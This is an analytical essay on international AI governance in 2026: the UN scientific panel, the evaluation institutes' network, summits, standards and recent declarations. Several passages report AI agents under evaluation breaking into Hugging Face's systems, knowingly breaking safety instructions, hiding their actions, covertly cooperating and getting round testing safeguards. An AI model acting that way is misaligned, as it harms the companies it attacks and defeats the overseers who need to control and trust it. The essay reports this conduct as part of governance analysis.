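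International institutions normally help with this kind of mistrust, but they now have more members and handle more complicated problems than they did after the Second World War, and their responsibilities overlap. At least four bodies have worked on AI standards, so a company can choose the one it likes best. A new institution might fill a gap, or it might only give companies another body to choose from.

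The famous precedents also had advantages that AI lacks. States founded the IAEA in 1957, when they were creating many international bodies, and it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The IPCC built on decades of cooperation between climate scientists. Roberts and colleagues did see one advantage for AI in how few places can build or regulate the most advanced systems. An agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, whereas global health requires many more countries to act.

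Roberts and colleagues recommended strengthening the existing regime complex and creating new bodies only as a second priority. This gives the modular view a political argument, which is that if talks stall in one organisation, work can continue in another. Climate policy shifted in a similar way after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, when attention moved from a single global bargain to action by cities, companies and individual states. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that AI involves more rivalry between states than climate does, and that small civil society groups cannot afford to attend every forum.

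However, giving a function to an existing body does not guarantee that anyone will perform it. By early 2024, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues preferred the OECD as a temporary source of expert guidance, perhaps with a mandate from the G20. The G20 had already delegated some work on international tax to the OECD. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, so a G20 mandate might make the OECD's work easier for China to accept. Roberts and colleagues were not confident that the G20 would agree, partly because China preferred to deal with AI through the UN.

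## Which of the functions are performed in 2026

Since August 2024, governments have started doing several of the jobs that an international AI agency might have done, though they have not built one. They created a scientific panel at the UN, linked their national institutes in a network, and kept meeting at summits. There is no evidence that the chapter influenced any of this, but its three domains are still useful for sorting the activity. Most of it is in scientific assessment and testing methods, and nobody has taken on international inspection.

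### Technical research and cooperation

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has become a regular publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The advisers give technical feedback, but the writers decide the content and endorse no particular policy. The writers also publish shorter updates between editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), for example, covered risk management and technical safeguards.

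China, Britain and the EU backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States declined to, though it had backed the previous edition. This need not affect the science, since governments never controlled the text. But it makes the report easier to ignore in the United States, where companies build most of the leading AI systems.

The UN General Assembly established a newer panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They come from every region and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), UN staff provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The panel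 writes annual reports on civilian AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs on urgent topics.

The panel's first output, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the panel first met. It covers seven areas, including the state of the science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's main warning was that current safeguards against harm cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It also described a problem for evidence-based policy, because governments that wait for clear proof may wait too long.

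Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports in 2024, and two now exist, though they differ from that plan. The UN report was meant to appear every few years with governments closely involved, but the UN panel reports every year and no government approves its text. Both reports are therefore fairly quick and independent, but governments can disown their findings more easily than the climate panel's. Coordinating the two is probably easier than Pouget and colleagues feared, because Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the UN panel. However, a government that distrusts his judgment has a reason to discount both.

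The panel already has critics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and he expects policies that rely on the report to repeat the omission. Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raised a broader concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argued that panels lose their authority if they fail to balance scientists' need for freedom from political influence with governments' need for findings they can use.

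The panel's work on a real emergency is more encouraging. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the breach about two months later, far faster than the climate panel produces its full assessments. The panel found that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic cybersecurity. It worried more deeply that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty about one as reassuring.

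All of this is assessment, which is only part of the first domain. There still seems to be no equivalent of CERN for AI safety, where governments would pool money and computing power to do research together.

### Safeguards and evaluations

The network of national institutes first met in November 2024. It has the same ten members today, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British institute. China is still not a member.

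The names of the network and its institutes have changed more than the membership. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate it. The new name fits fairly well, since the members work on how to test models but do not jointly decide whether a model is safe.

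Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial in which they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering accurately from a given text, and performance in several languages. They learned that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. Later exercises tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks.

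If two institutes can get different scores from the same model, they need to agree on methods before sharing results. The network finished its first guidance document on testing methods when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies or governments. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable questions, and keep settings and scoring comparable. It also covers logging, debugging and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The network plans more guidance, especially on agents.

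This work is useful, and evaluators in any country can read it, but test results are harder to share. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but with "selective disclosure" of the details. An evaluator would withhold, for instance, questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and any tricks that got round a model's refusals. Publishing these could help an attacker or spoil the test, since a model might learn the questions in training. The policy is sensible, but it means a country without its own specialists must often accept another's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

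National interest limits sharing as well. After CAISI hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, its parent agency, NIST (2026), said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This is normal for a government body, but an international agency's staff would have a duty to the whole membership, even if they sometimes failed in it.

The power to delay a release is also national. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, to allow time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. These interventions go well beyond the goodwill the institutes relied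 on in 2024.

People outside the US government cannot easily check how it makes these decisions. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but chose not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Allied governments may have seen it privately, but an independent evaluator in Nairobi or Paris cannot use it, which undermines the network's effort to make tests comparable.

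The Hugging Face breach also exposed a gap in what the institutes test. Much of the debate in 2024 was about testing models before release. OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was still evaluating them, so a test just before release would have come too late. To catch such cases, someone outside the company would need to know which systems it was running internally and how well it had isolated them, and no international body has that job.

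No one carries out safeguards for AI in the nuclear sense, where inspectors check what a state has declared. A United Nations (2025) brief on how this might work for frontier AI called computing power one of the most promising things to check, because developers cannot do without it. Governments could track where the hardware goes, or require design changes that make it possible to monitor. This is close to Belfield's argument for an AI version of the IAEA. But no state has agreed to let foreign inspectors use these techniques.

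### Policymaking and governance support

Governments have many places to discuss AI. The summits that began at Bletchley continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. The Seoul summit produced the Frontier Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies. After that, safety became one topic among many. The United States and Britain declined to sign the main statement in Paris, and India named its summit the AI Impact Summit. Each host can choose a new theme, so the summits are a poor way to follow up on old promises.

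The UN now offers a more regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel's next annual report will inform the New York meeting. Poorer countries can take part without an invitation from a rich host. But the Dialogue is not a negotiation, and a two-day meeting once a year can do little to help a regulator who needs to draft a rule next month.

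Standards could offer that regulator more practical help. The main international venue is a joint committee of two private organisations, ISO and IEC, where national delegations have equal votes. Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* lists its limits. The committee responds to members' proposals rather than setting its own agenda. It usually revises a standard only every five years, although it can start sooner, and most of its standards are behind a paywall. Its early work on AI dealt largely with terminology and general risk management, and much less with frontier models. In June 2025, Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi also raised doubts about standardising frontier AI.

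Fort wanted the safety institutes to work with three groups of countries. She rated each group on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it had.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | A standard it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
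| The US and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Countries worldwide | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work internally |

The ratings are Fort's judgments, but events have followed them fairly closely. The network has nearly the same members as the first group, except that Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Declaration, have no separate seats, and Kenya has joined. As she would have predicted, this small group produced testing guidance within two years and has had trouble claiming to speak for anyone else. It has not agreed on safety thresholds, which would be much more contentious because they would determine when companies have to stop.

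Wider agreement might come through the G20. Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Because China belongs to the G20, this might give the network's methods a larger audience, but it could also slow them down if 20 governments argue over details that ten institutes had settled.

### Calls for more in 2026

Much of the recent pressure for stronger institutions has come from people who build AI. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would have to include a way to check whether companies had slowed down, because companies could not rely on trusting one another to do so. The letter is therefore a request to one government for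 the function that nobody performs.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. They also raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Their text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days later on 23 September, Bengio asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

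A milder follow-up came on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format and gather them in a public collection. They give the network of institutes a role in making results comparable, which would take it beyond advice on methods. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which at least addresses the kind of failure that hit Hugging Face.

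The declaration is much vaguer on international powers. Companies must comply with standards that *national* authorities set or recognise. The signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning about incidents, building on existing arrangements, but they leave open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The version the Prime Minister of Canada posted on the day of the signing, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version, posted the next day, adds verification, but none of the commitments that follow creates an inspector. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

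The United States and China have instead begun to deal with each other directly, although in July Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described them as moving apart. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. The dialogue was due to meet by November.

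Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

An incident channel is a small step, but it fits Fort's view of what these two countries could manage. It requires neither shared values nor access to each other's models. In a crisis, it might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, since officials who have never spoken are unlikely to trust a sudden message. The governments will also need to agree on what to report. Neither government's version of the sentence announcing the channel defines an incident, and it is unclear whether Washington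 would have had to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face breach.
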